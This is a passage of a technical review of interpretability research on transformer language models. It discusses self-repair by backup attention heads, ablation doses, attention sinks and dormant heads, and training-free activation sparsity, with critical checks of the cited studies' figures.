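Rushing and Nanda checked this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Averaged over heads in several models, the rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect.

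The 30% figure is rough. Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average, and the rescaling often exceeded the whole direct effect. They also sometimes describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair rather than of the direct effect.

Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that stop erasing a head's output once the head is removed. Suppose a head adds 1 logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the output falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

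A few neurons can account for much of the self-repair. In over 40% of the cases tested on Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP offset at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8. The neurons that compensate vary with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each direction, and their effects partly cancelled, so adding up only the strongest compensators overstates the repair.

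Rushing and Nanda also doubted that backup heads are merely spares. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even when no head has been removed. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups copied the name in the Mary-and-John task too. One possible reason is that each layer refines the current prediction, so a later head does whatever an earlier head has left undone. The evidence for this is mixed, since induction heads, for example, didn't seem to undergo self-repair.

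### Gradient size and joint removal in small transformers

Redundancy also makes it harder to say which components a gradient should pick out. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Each model had 20 components, with four heads and one MLP in each of its four layers.

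Ye measured the size of the loss gradient with respect to each component's weights, adjusted for the number of weights. Attribution patching uses gradients with respect to activations instead, so Ye's results aren't a direct test of the methods in the previous section.

Ye compared the gradient ranking with a ranking of components by how much accuracy fell when each was mean-ablated alone. The average rank correlation was 0.72 over nine training runs for reversal and 0.27 over ten for sorting. Individual sorting runs ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages of 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting.

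Ye calls components "Gradient Bloats" if they ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by single ablation. In the sorting models, removing one lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times more damage than expected from the individual results.

The ratio is too high because it divides the damage from removing several components by the average damage from removing one. Ye doesn't state how many components the joint test removed, but counts 35 such heads across the ten runs, an average of 3.5 per run. If the test removed all of them, their separate effects add up to about 11 points, and the joint drop is about four times that sum. If the test also removed MLPs, the ratio would be even lower.

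The runs also differed widely. In one, removing a single component raised accuracy by 0.5 points on average, but removing the whole group lowered it by 73 points, to zero. In another, removing a single component lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing the group lowered it by 14. The second group must have contained at least two components, so the separate drops added up to at least 18 points, more than the joint drop.

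Some of the excess may come from how Ye measured accuracy. Ye counted a list as correct only if every number in it was correct, so a model can lose much of its margin before its accuracy falls. Several small losses of margin could then together cause a sudden drop in accuracy, even if no component was compensating for another.

Ye treats the effect of removing a single component as its true importance, and so concludes that the gradient overvalues the Bloats. The joint test gives a reason to doubt that standard. In the sorting models, removing the two leading Bloats together lowered performance by 25.4 points, while removing the two leading "Hidden Heroes", which had small gradients but large single effects, lowered it by 13.9. Both figures varied a lot between runs, and in the reversal models removing the Bloats had the smaller effect, 10.1 points against 36.4 for the Hidden Heroes. Still,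 in the sorting models, the Bloats had large gradients and mattered as a group, even though single ablation had made them look dispensable.

### Finding backups by removing what they back up

Gong and colleagues developed a procedure for finding components that become important only when others are missing. It begins with a primary set, $\mathcal{S}$, that the researcher chooses.

1. Ablate each remaining component $u$ in the intact model and record the change in the logits.
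2. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
3. With the primary set still missing, ablate each remaining component again and record the further change.
4. Rank the components by how much their effect grew.

If $z_M$ denotes the logits after ablating the set $M$, the score is

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\mathcal{S}} - z_{\mathcal{S}\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big),$$

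$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\Big].$$

Here $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average logit change weighted by those probabilities. The measure gives more weight to likely tokens, isn't affected by any shift that all logits share, and can be computed without knowing the right answer.

In the OR example, removing B has no effect while A is present but reduces the output by 3 logits once A is gone, so B's score is positive. Removing a useless head has no effect either way, so its score is zero. Gong and colleagues prove that a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model are not always enough to distinguish a redundant component from a useless one.

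They tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set, to see whether it ranked the eight documented backups above the other 133 heads. The score in the table below is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method, intact model | 0.665 |
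| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Correlated activity with the name movers, intact model | 0.93 |
| Growth in that gradient score after removal | 0.938 |
| Growth in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Most of the method's performance comes from comparing before and after removal, since a gradient method performs almost as well once it makes the same comparison. Even so, a short list would miss many of the backups, because only four of the eight were among the method's top eight heads and about six were in its top 20.

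Measurements on the intact model can also help identify backups. Heads whose output norms rise and fall with those of the name movers are often backups, and ranking heads by this correlation gives a score of 0.93. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only information about each component separately. The correlation scores well partly because it favours late layers, where all the backups are. Among the heads of layers 9 to 11, its score falls to 0.776, while conditional co-ablation still reaches 0.909.

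The method depends on removing the right primary set. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random triples of heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in layer depth and in the damage their removal caused. Using these triples as the primary set gave an average score of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Researchers therefore can't rely on the method to find backup components unless they already know the main ones.

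To check whether the backups' response matters, the researchers removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. When they instead held the method's own top eight heads fixed, it fell by 0.90, so the selected heads that aren't on the documented list may also take part in the repair.

Evidence from other parts of the model is weaker. The growth score correlated with the repair each head carried in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit worked better than adding random ones. In five of the eight, it also worked better than adding the model's next strongest induction heads, which is a more demanding comparison.

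### Ablation as a dose

A full ablation shows the model's response at only one ablation strength, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on when a signal disappears from a component whose contribution changes steadily as the signal weakens. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the ablation strength and argue that self-repair changes steadily with it.

The researchers asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed in one fact. In every model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict.

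Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. With midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$, they set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

If the two activations are 5 and 3, a dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves the neuron at 5, a dose of 0 moves it to 4, and a dose of −1 moves it to 3. At a dose of 0, the neuron has the same activation for the true statement and the false one.

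At each dose, they measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the verdict. These parts were single neurons or fixed directions in the output of a head or MLP. The researchers replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had received the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the right verdict's margin fell. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution followed roughly a straight line:

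$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A direction with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, because it contributes more to the right verdict as the core's signal weakens. For one neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted constant is −1.79 and the slope is −1.16. Its contribution is therefore −2.95 in the unaltered model and −1.79 at a dose of 0. The neuron opposes the right verdict in both cases, but by 1.16 logits less when the core's signal is gone. That change would count as repair in an ablation study, even though no inactive component has become active.

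Ahmad and colleagues report that 68 of 81 directions follow the law, 52 of them counterweights. They counted a direction only if its slope differed reliably from zero. This shows that the direction responds to the core, but it doesn't test whether the response is linear.

Doses of 0.5 and −0.5, run after the lines were fitted, were a better test of the shape. The lines explained 65–91% of the variance at these doses, depending on the model. A quadratic curve through the same three fitted doses had about a sixth of the lines' squared error. The response is therefore smooth and close to linear, but measurably curved. Beyond a dose of −1, it levels off and the line no longer fits.

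The share of counterweights could also differ in another selection of directions. Ahmad and colleagues chose these directions because their output weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity.

The method was then applied to GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads from the published circuit are in later layers, where the change can affect them. Seven of these had a reliable slope and no dominant curvature, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope (−0.886), followed by a backup name mover (−0.127).

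Two of the other three heads, both backups, had slopes indistinguishable from zero. The third, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response because it mostly reads the core through head 10.7. Adding head 10.7 to the core made the response of 11.10 nearly straight. The count also depends on the reference run. With the reference used for the larger models, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

One of the two flat backups was head 10.6, which Gong and colleagues present as an example of a dormant backup. When they removed three name movers, the head's direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 logits. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues altered two name movers and measured a total effect rather than a direct one.

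### A steady response or several mechanisms

A separate experiment supports the view that backup heads respond gradually. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter and measured the drop in logits from ablating a backup at each level. The average drop grew steadily, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. These are averages over eight heads and many prompts, so individual heads could still switch on abruptly at different points.

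Ahmad and colleagues describe compensation as the release of a force that already opposes the core. That description fits the Qwen neuron and the copy-suppression head, but it fits the backup name movers less well, because together they add 0.57 logits to the right answer in the intact model. In the straight-line law, a backup head that supports the right answer would have a positive constant and a negative slope. With a constant of 0.9 and a slope of −0.8, for instance, it would contribute 0.1 in an ordinary run and 0.9 once the core's signal was gone. A cut-off of 0.2 would discard this head, although the model would depend on it after losing the core.

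Ahmad and colleagues also offer an explanation for the noise in earlier studies. Every ordinary ablation applies some dose, but the researcher doesn't choose it. If a component's activations on two partner prompts are 5 and 3, setting the component to zero is a dose of −4. If the activations are 5 and 4.8, the same ablation is a dose of −49. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of head 9.6 gave a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. The same kind of ablation can therefore produce very different responses.

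This may explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw, but the new study didn't reanalyse their data. Rushing and Nanda used ordinary text, where a prompt has no natural partner and the dose isn't defined.

Rescaling by normalisation and the response of later components are separate mechanisms that can both contribute to the same repair. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation, far below the earlier estimate of about 30% of a head's direct effect. However, they replaced the core's signal with a different one, which needn't shorten the residual stream, and they note that their check doesn't carry over to ablations that delete a component. Gong and colleagues did delete the name movers, and when they froze the normalisation, the backups kept about 80% of their growth.

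The evidence for a single law covers true-or-false verdicts at one token position and ten heads in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the law holds when a model generates longer text. They also say their results don't rule out a component that is almost unconnected to the core in normal operation and activates only under ablation.

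## Classifying whole attention heads as inactive

Testing for redundancy takes many runs of the model. A faster method is to compute one score for each attention head from a single ordinary run and classify the head as inactive if its score falls on one side of a cut-off. Many heads seem to write very little to the residual stream on most text. They can do this because of how the softmax works.

### How a head can write almost nothing

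A head's attention weights sum to one, so it must attend to something even when no token contains useful information for it. In many trained models, it then attends to an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives a lot of attention although it carries little meaning. The sink's value vector tends to be close to zero, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, describe this as a gate. Let $A_{is}$ be the attention that position $i$ gives to the sink $s$, and let $\bar v_i$ be the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. Before the output projection, the head computes

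$$r_i = A_{is}\, v_s + (1 - A_{is})\, \bar v_i.$$

If $v_s$ is zero, the head's output is $\bar v_i$ multiplied by the gate $1 - A_{is}$. A head that gives the sink 95% of its attention then writes 5% of what it would write without the sink. Each position has its own gate, so the same head can write almost nothing at one token and be fully active at the next.

Some newer models have a built-in way for a head to contribute little to the output. GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, adds a learned number to the softmax's denominator. This number takes up attention but has no value vector. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by an explicit gate. Fu and colleagues note that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive substantial attention even though the model has a learned sink, so a score for idle heads in that model would have to count attention to both.

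The sink's value vector has to be short for this to work. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, consider a head that gives a sink at least $1 - \epsilon$ of its attention and writes an output no longer than $\delta$. If no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, they prove that

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 2$, the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.21. A head that spreads its attention more widely can also be idle if the value vectors it reads are all short or cancel each other out.

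Fesser and colleagues call the sink-based version an adaptive no-op, after the computer instruction that does nothing. They trained a single head to output zero for tokens with a certain feature and copy all other tokens, which a permanently inactive head couldn't do. In every run, the head learned to direct attention from tokens with the feature to a sink with a near-zero value vector.

Tianyu Guo and others had described such heads in language models in 2024 and called them dormant. One was the Llama-2-7B head mentioned earlier, which mattered on GitHub text but not on Wikipedia text. Guo's group identified dormant heads by their attention weights alone. A common score based on attention weights, from Xiangming Gu and others, is a head's average attention to the first token.

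### Twelve scores and one test

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues asked how many heads a model can do without and whether attention weights are the right way to find them. They compared six basic scores. Here $N$ is the number of positions, which are numbered from 0, and $H$ is entropy, which is low when a position attends to only a few tokens.

| Score | Formula | Flags a head when the score is |
|---|---|---|
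| Attention to the first token | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_{i0}$ | high |
| Entropy of attention | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(A_{i,:})$ | low |
| First token's value norm | $\lVert v_0\rVert$ | low |
| Average value norm | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert v_i\rVert$ | low |
| Last token's output norm | $\lVert r_{N-1}\rVert$ | low |
| Average output norm | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert r_i\rVert$ | low |

The other six divide each of these by its average over the heads in the same layer, which matters because norms differ greatly between layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value norm of 1.0 may be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

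The scores select different heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers set every cut-off to flag about 10% of heads. For each score not based on first-token attention, fewer than 19% of the heads it flagged were also flagged by first-token attention. Choosing heads at random would give an overlap of about 10%.

They then tested the scores on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The test questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects.

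1. Record each score's distribution on MMLU prompts and set seven cut-offs, at the quantiles that flag 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 30% of heads.
2. For each question, score every head afresh and set the outputs of the flagged heads to zero.
3. Find the largest share of heads that can be zeroed while accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.

The family averages below come from the results for individual models:

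| Models | First-token attention | Best of the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (4 models) | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| OLMo-2 (4 models) | 1.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (6 models) | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| All 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The layer-normalised average output norm was the best score for eight of the 14 models. First-token attention was best for three, by small margins. The average share of removable heads was higher on two other multiple-choice tests, at 21.38% on PIQA, which asks about everyday physics, and 14.45% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. With first-token attention, the shares were 10.01% and 6.90%.

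First-token attention performs poorly partly because the first token isn't always the main sink. OLMo-2 models use additional sinks, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token. A small output norm can identify an inactive head wherever the sink is.

The output norm also needed less adjustment between datasets. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the researchers looked for the cut-off that would flag 15% of heads on each one:

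| Dataset | First-token attention | Layer-normalised output norm |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.077 | 0.457 |
| PIQA | 0.265 | 0.435 |
| WinoGrande | 0.109 | 0.473 |

The attention cut-off varies by a factor of 3.4, while the output-norm cut-off varies by less than 10%. The attention cut-offs are also surprisingly low. On MMLU, a head counts as potentially inactive once it gives the first token an average of 8% of its attention, which is too little to suggest a sink.

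### How far the 12% figure can be trusted

The 12.18% averages each model's best result from 11 scores, chosen after seeing the model's accuracy, while the 4.61% comes from a single score, so the comparison is too favourable to the new scores. Someone with a new model wouldn't know which score to use, and the best one can change with the task. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best score was the layer-normalised output norm on MMLU and the first token's value norm on PIQA. But choosing the best score doesn't explain the whole gap. In the three fine-tuned OLMo-2 models, the layer-normalised output norm alone classified 19–21% of heads as inactive on MMLU, compared with about 2% for first-token attention.

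Calling the zeroed heads "inactive" also overstates how little some of them wrote. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a cut-off of 0.457 selects the 15% of heads whose output is less than 46% as long as their layer's average. But 19.54% of heads could be zeroed with little effect on MMLU accuracy, so some of them must have written vectors nearly half as long as average, or longer.

A cut-off on a layer-normalised score can be stable even when the heads' outputs are not. If every head in a layer wrote a vector a tenth as long on another dataset, all the normalised scores would stay the same. The share of heads flagged in each layer was stable across the three datasets, but the flagged heads could differ between datasets. These cut-offs were calibrated on only one model.

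The output projection was a smaller problem. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had measured norms before the projection, but they repeated the test on three models using the norm of the vector written to the residual stream. The removable share of heads fell from 10.97% to 9.88% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.29% to 5.95% in Qwen2.5-3B, and rose from 7.54% to 9.04% in Qwen2.5-7B. The number of removable heads is therefore similar under both measures, though they may not be the same heads.

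Accuracy is a lenient test, partly because it reflects only the net change in correct answers. One percentage point of MMLU is about 140 questions, so if 1,000 answers changed from right to wrong and 900 from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by 0.7 points. Accuracy also doesn't reflect shrinking margins when the answers stay the same, as the toy network showed. And a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether the model still writes fluently, follows instructions or copies a name correctly from a long document.

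Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran the model only once per question and didn't test generated text. They point out that generation has more chances to fail, because wrongly zeroing a single head could corrupt all the text that follows. As it stands, their best score can't save any attention computation, because one has to compute a head's output before measuring its norm.

Models with nearly the same distribution of scores can differ a lot in how many heads they can lose, which is another reason for caution. Fine-tuning hardly changed the distribution in the OLMo-2 models, yet the removable share on MMLU was 8.34% in the base model and 18.95% after the first stage of fine-tuning. The share is a coarse measure, though, because it depends on seven cut-offs and on whether accuracy falls just inside or outside the 1% limit.

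Fu and colleagues give a higher figure, citing this study and one other for the claim that models keep their accuracy when over 25% of heads are zeroed. No model in this study reached 25% on MMLU, although five of the 14 did on PIQA.

### Heads that are idle only on some inputs

A cut-off set on ordinary text can wrongly classify induction heads as inactive. These heads continue repeated sequences, so they have little to do on text without repetition. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, measured their attention in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. On general text, the induction heads looked like pure sinks. In GPT-2, heads 5.1, 7.2 and 8.1 gave 79–97% of their attention to a marker at the start of the text.

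Li then gave the models a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. The induction heads still attended to the marker during the first copy, but during the second they put 84–93% of their attention on the tokens that induction requires. Heads that always attend to the previous token hardly changed.

Li summarised the change with the Kreiss constant, which measures how much repeated application of a head's attention matrix can temporarily amplify differences between positions. For GPT-2's induction heads, the constant rose from 1.0–1.6 on general text to 2.0–2.8 on repeated sequences. After correcting for how concentrated the attention was, Li found that the change across all heads correlated with how strongly a head behaves like an induction head (0.43 in GPT-2, 0.44 in Pythia, but only 0.18 in Llama). Li analysed attention, not head outputs, so the experiment doesn't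 show that the induction heads wrote nothing on general text.

A permanent list of inactive heads based on general text could therefore include heads that the model needs when a phrase repeats. The test by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues partly avoids this by rescoring the heads on every input, but most of its scores are averages over all positions. Suppose a head writes a vector of length 3 at 1% of positions and of length 0.1 everywhere else, so its average output norm is about 0.13. If its layer's average is 1, a cut-off of 0.457 would remove the head even at the few positions where it is most active.

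Text length also affects how many heads are classified as inactive, especially when the classification uses attention scores. In longer texts, there are more tokens to attend to, and the first token's share of attention tends to shrink. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues followed three texts through OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and found that first-token attention flagged fewer heads as the texts got longer. The share flagged by output norm fluctuated at first and then settled. In Qwen2.5-7B, a few heads gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on web text of varied length, but practically none did on MMLU prompts, which run to about 3,000 tokens.

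Fu and colleagues seem to contradict these results. They report that only a fixed subset of heads contributes to what a model generates, which they call head collapse. They averaged each head's gate over all tokens in a dataset and found that the pattern of high and low averages was very similar across datasets. Both findings can be right, because most heads could have low average gates in every dataset and still switch on for particular inputs.

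Low average gates may also result from how a model was trained. Fu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters using three kinds of attention, each with and without a penalty for using heads unevenly. The penalty raised average benchmark accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 0.15 to 1.40 percentage points. This suggests that uneven use wastes some capacity, but it doesn't show that one can remove little-used heads from a trained model.

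### Do attention sinks do any work?

Heads that attend heavily to a sink are not always safe to remove, as they should be if the sink only absorbs unneeded attention. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video, audio and text, and measured accuracy on a benchmark of audio and video hallucinations. Removing head 15.3 (layer 15, head 3), which had a sink score of 0.755, raised accuracy by 1.36%, but removing head 24.10, which had a similar score of 0.776, lowered it by 3.91%. Removing the head with the highest sink score (0.877) of the six they list lowered accuracy by 2.68%.

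One would expect neither an increase nor a decrease from an inert head. But the six listed heads are examples of opposite effects, so they don't show how many sink heads matter, and Yoo and colleagues report no error bars for them. Their conclusion about attention scores still agrees with the poor results for first-token attention on MMLU.

Li reached a similar conclusion with many more features, including a head's attention to the first token, the entropy of its attention and several properties of its weights. None of the feature sets predicted which heads mattered under ablation in GPT-2, Pythia-410m or Llama-3-8B, and they explained almost none of the variation on held-out heads. Li suggests that a head's importance depends on how it is connected to the rest of the model. Li's features didn't include output norms, so the result isn't evidence against the output-norm score.

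Removing a head removes everything it writes, including information from ordinary tokens. To test only the sink's contribution, one can keep the head and set the sink's value vector to zero. Fu and colleagues did this for the first token in heads whose average attention to it exceeded 75%. MMLU accuracy barely changed, going from 75.42 to 75.46 in Qwen3-8B and staying at 79.05 in Qwen3-14B.

Making the same change in every head lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU accuracy by 25 percentage points, to 50.27. This is a large drop, although Fu and colleagues describe the loss across all heads as negligible. Accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems barely changed (87.64 to 87.57), and the MMLU drop was smaller in Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy fell to 74.67. The first token's value therefore seems to matter in heads that attend to it less strongly, at least when all of them lose it together.

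Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, argue that sinks actively suppress information. They gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B and tested the model on 128 passages of educational web text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose steadily as the vector shrank. This fits the drop in Qwen3-8B, because both experiments changed heads with weak sink attention as well as those with strong sink attention.

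They explain the effect by direction. Their contribution weight measures how much token $j$ adds to an attention layer's output $o_i$ along that output's own direction:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (A_{ij} W_O v_j)}{\|o_i\|^2}.$$

These weights sum to one across all tokens and heads. A negative weight means that the token's contribution opposes the output. Attention alone explained 8% of the variation in the first token's contribution weights, compared with 45% for other tokens. The length and direction of the first token's value vector together explained 73% of the variation in its weights. The first token's value vectors pointed slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while other tokens' value vectors had a similarity of about +0.2 with one another.

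This opposition could be useful if a head gives small amounts of attention to many irrelevant tokens. These tokens' value vectors point in similar directions, so their contributions add up, and the sink's vector would cancel part of the total. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the sink's value to zero, head outputs with small norms moved towards the direction shared by the other tokens' value vectors, as expected if the sink had been cancelling part of their total. They didn't show that this drift caused the rise in perplexity.

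They also found that a head's output can be shortest when the sink receives less than all of the attention. In their approximation, if the sink receives a share $\alpha$ of the attention, the output's length is

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2\|v_s\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the typical length of the other value vectors and $\gamma$ is their average dot product with the sink's. Suppose $\kappa = 1$, the sink's vector has length 0.3, and their cosine similarity is −0.2, so $\gamma = -0.06$. The output is then shortest at $\alpha \approx 0.88$, where its length is 0.27, compared with 0.30 when the sink receives all the attention.

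This minimum can occur without opposition from the sink, though Cunningham and Muça Cirone attribute it to that opposition. With $\gamma = 0$, the output is still shortest at $\alpha \approx 0.92$. The formula gives a minimum below full attention whenever $\gamma$ is less than $\|v_s\|^2$, so the measured angle is better evidence of opposition than the position of the minimum. With or without opposition, more attention to the sink doesn't always make the output smaller.

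The no-op account and the active account differ less than they seem to, because a short value vector can still dominate the output of a nearly idle head. Suppose the other tokens' value vectors have an average length of 1, and the sink's has a length of 0.1 but receives 95% of the attention. The sink then contributes a vector of length 0.095, while everything else contributes 0.05. Treating the sink's value as zero would drop the larger term. Summed over many heads, these small vectors could matter even though each head looks idle.

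Yoo and colleagues describe this term as a shared bias, since every position that attends to the sink receives a multiple of the same vector. In a language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the first position can attend only to itself. If every text starts with the same marker, that marker's value vector is therefore the same on every input and can't carry information about the text. Only the amount of attention the marker receives can vary. Sinks later in the text, such as punctuation marks, can collect information from the tokens before them.

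Vision transformers don't have this restriction, because every position can attend to every other. Fesser and colleagues found two kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a large image model. In early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens, as a no-op requires. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of normal length and sent nearly the same update to every position, a behavior the researchers call broadcasting. Attention patterns alone weren't enough to distinguish the two kinds.

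The interventions distinguished no-op sinks from broadcasting sinks. Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero, or swapping it for another sink's value, hardly changed the final image representations. Giving it an ordinary token's value or blocking attention to it was disruptive. Removing a broadcasting sink's contribution had a larger effect than zeroing a no-op sink's value.

Blocking attention to a no-op sink can do harm, which complicates one argument that sinks in language models carry information. Yoo and colleagues removed the sink pattern in Qwen2.5-Omni by zeroing the largest coordinate of the sink's key vectors. Accuracy on one video benchmark fell from 65.79% to 61.31%, and they concluded that the sink's keys carry functional information. But heads that can no longer attend to a sink must attend to other tokens and write whatever those contain, so accuracy could fall even if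 the sink's only function was to keep the heads' outputs small.

The remaining disagreement is whether the direction of a sink's value vector matters or only its small length. Setting the vector to zero removes both its length and its direction, so it can't settle the question. Replacing it with a vector of the same length but a different direction would be a more direct test in language models.

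## Removing or disturbing small activations throughout a model

A score for a whole head is coarse, because the head can write almost nothing at most positions and still matter at a few. A finer method applies a cut-off to individual activations, separately at each token, throughout the model.

Researchers test many small activations at once by setting them to zero, by disturbing the residual stream slightly, or by proving a limit on how much the output can change. A proof can establish the strongest form of inertness because it covers every input in a region. Zeroing establishes a weaker form because it removes many activations together, but only on the tested inputs. Disturbing the stream establishes the least because it removes nothing the model computed.

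### Exact zeros and small values

An MLP writes $\sum_i a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its output vector. Many older models compute $a_i$ with the ReLU function, $\max(0, x)$, which returns exactly zero for every negative input. When a neuron's activation is zero, it adds nothing to the residual stream, however long its output vector is. Skipping all such neurons at once leaves the model's output unchanged, because every later component receives the same input as before.

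This is a complete guarantee, but only for one token in one text. It fails if someone also removes non-zero components, because that can raise an inactive neuron's input above zero.

Newer models mostly use smooth functions such as SiLU, which multiplies $x$ by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with $x$. For an input of −1, ReLU returns 0 and SiLU returns about −0.27. Strongly negative inputs give values close to zero, but almost never exactly zero. Most of these models also multiply two quantities to get each activation:

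$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_d\big((W_u x) \odot \sigma(W_g x)\big).$$

Here $\sigma(W_g x)$ is the gate, $W_u x$ is the up-projection, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. Even a gate value as small as 0.02 gives an activation of 1 if the neuron's up-projection is 50.

### TEAL and its 40–50% sparsity

Activation sparsity is the share of activations that are zero, either naturally or because someone set them to zero. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) reports that it reaches about 95% in the MLPs of ReLU transformers. The paper's method, TEAL, imposes sparsity on newer models without retraining them.

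1. Run the model on generic text and record the entries of the vector that each weight matrix receives.
2. For each matrix, choose a share $p$ of entries to remove, and set the cut-off $t_p$ so that a share $p$ of the recorded entries have an absolute value of at most $t_p$.
3. When using the model, set every entry at or below the cut-off to zero and skip the weights that would have multiplied it.

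The shares differ between the seven matrices in each layer (four for attention and three for the MLP). TEAL starts with no sparsity and repeatedly raises the share for the matrix where the increase adds the least error to the layer's output, until the layer reaches its target sparsity. For Llama-3-8B, this search takes less than an hour on one GPU.

The zeroed entries include MLP neurons, coordinates of the attention heads' outputs, and coordinates of the residual stream in the input to a single matrix. Zeroing a residual-stream coordinate in one matrix's input does not delete a component's contribution, because the contribution can still reach other matrices and the final logits.

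Liu and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Share zeroed | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.07 | 3.12 | 5.87 | 2.93 |
| 25% | 5.09 | 3.13 | 5.94 | 3.02 |
| 40% | 5.22 | 3.25 | 6.21 | 3.52 |
| 50% | 5.43 | 3.50 | 6.67 | 4.30 |
| 65% | 6.62 | 4.28 | 9.06 | 6.29 |

They describe the damage at 40–50% sparsity as minimal. That seems fair for Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity rises by 7% at 50% sparsity, but less so for Llama-3-70B, whose perplexity rises by 47%. On question-answering and reasoning tasks, both 70B models tolerated more sparsity than their smaller versions. The choice of measure therefore affects whether the larger Llama-3 model looks more or less dependent on its small activations.

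The perplexity test also zeroed no activations in the first half of each text. Liu and colleagues found that most of the damage from zeroing activations in a prompt came from its first tokens, probably because these serve as attention sinks. The 40–50% figure therefore doesn't apply to those tokens.

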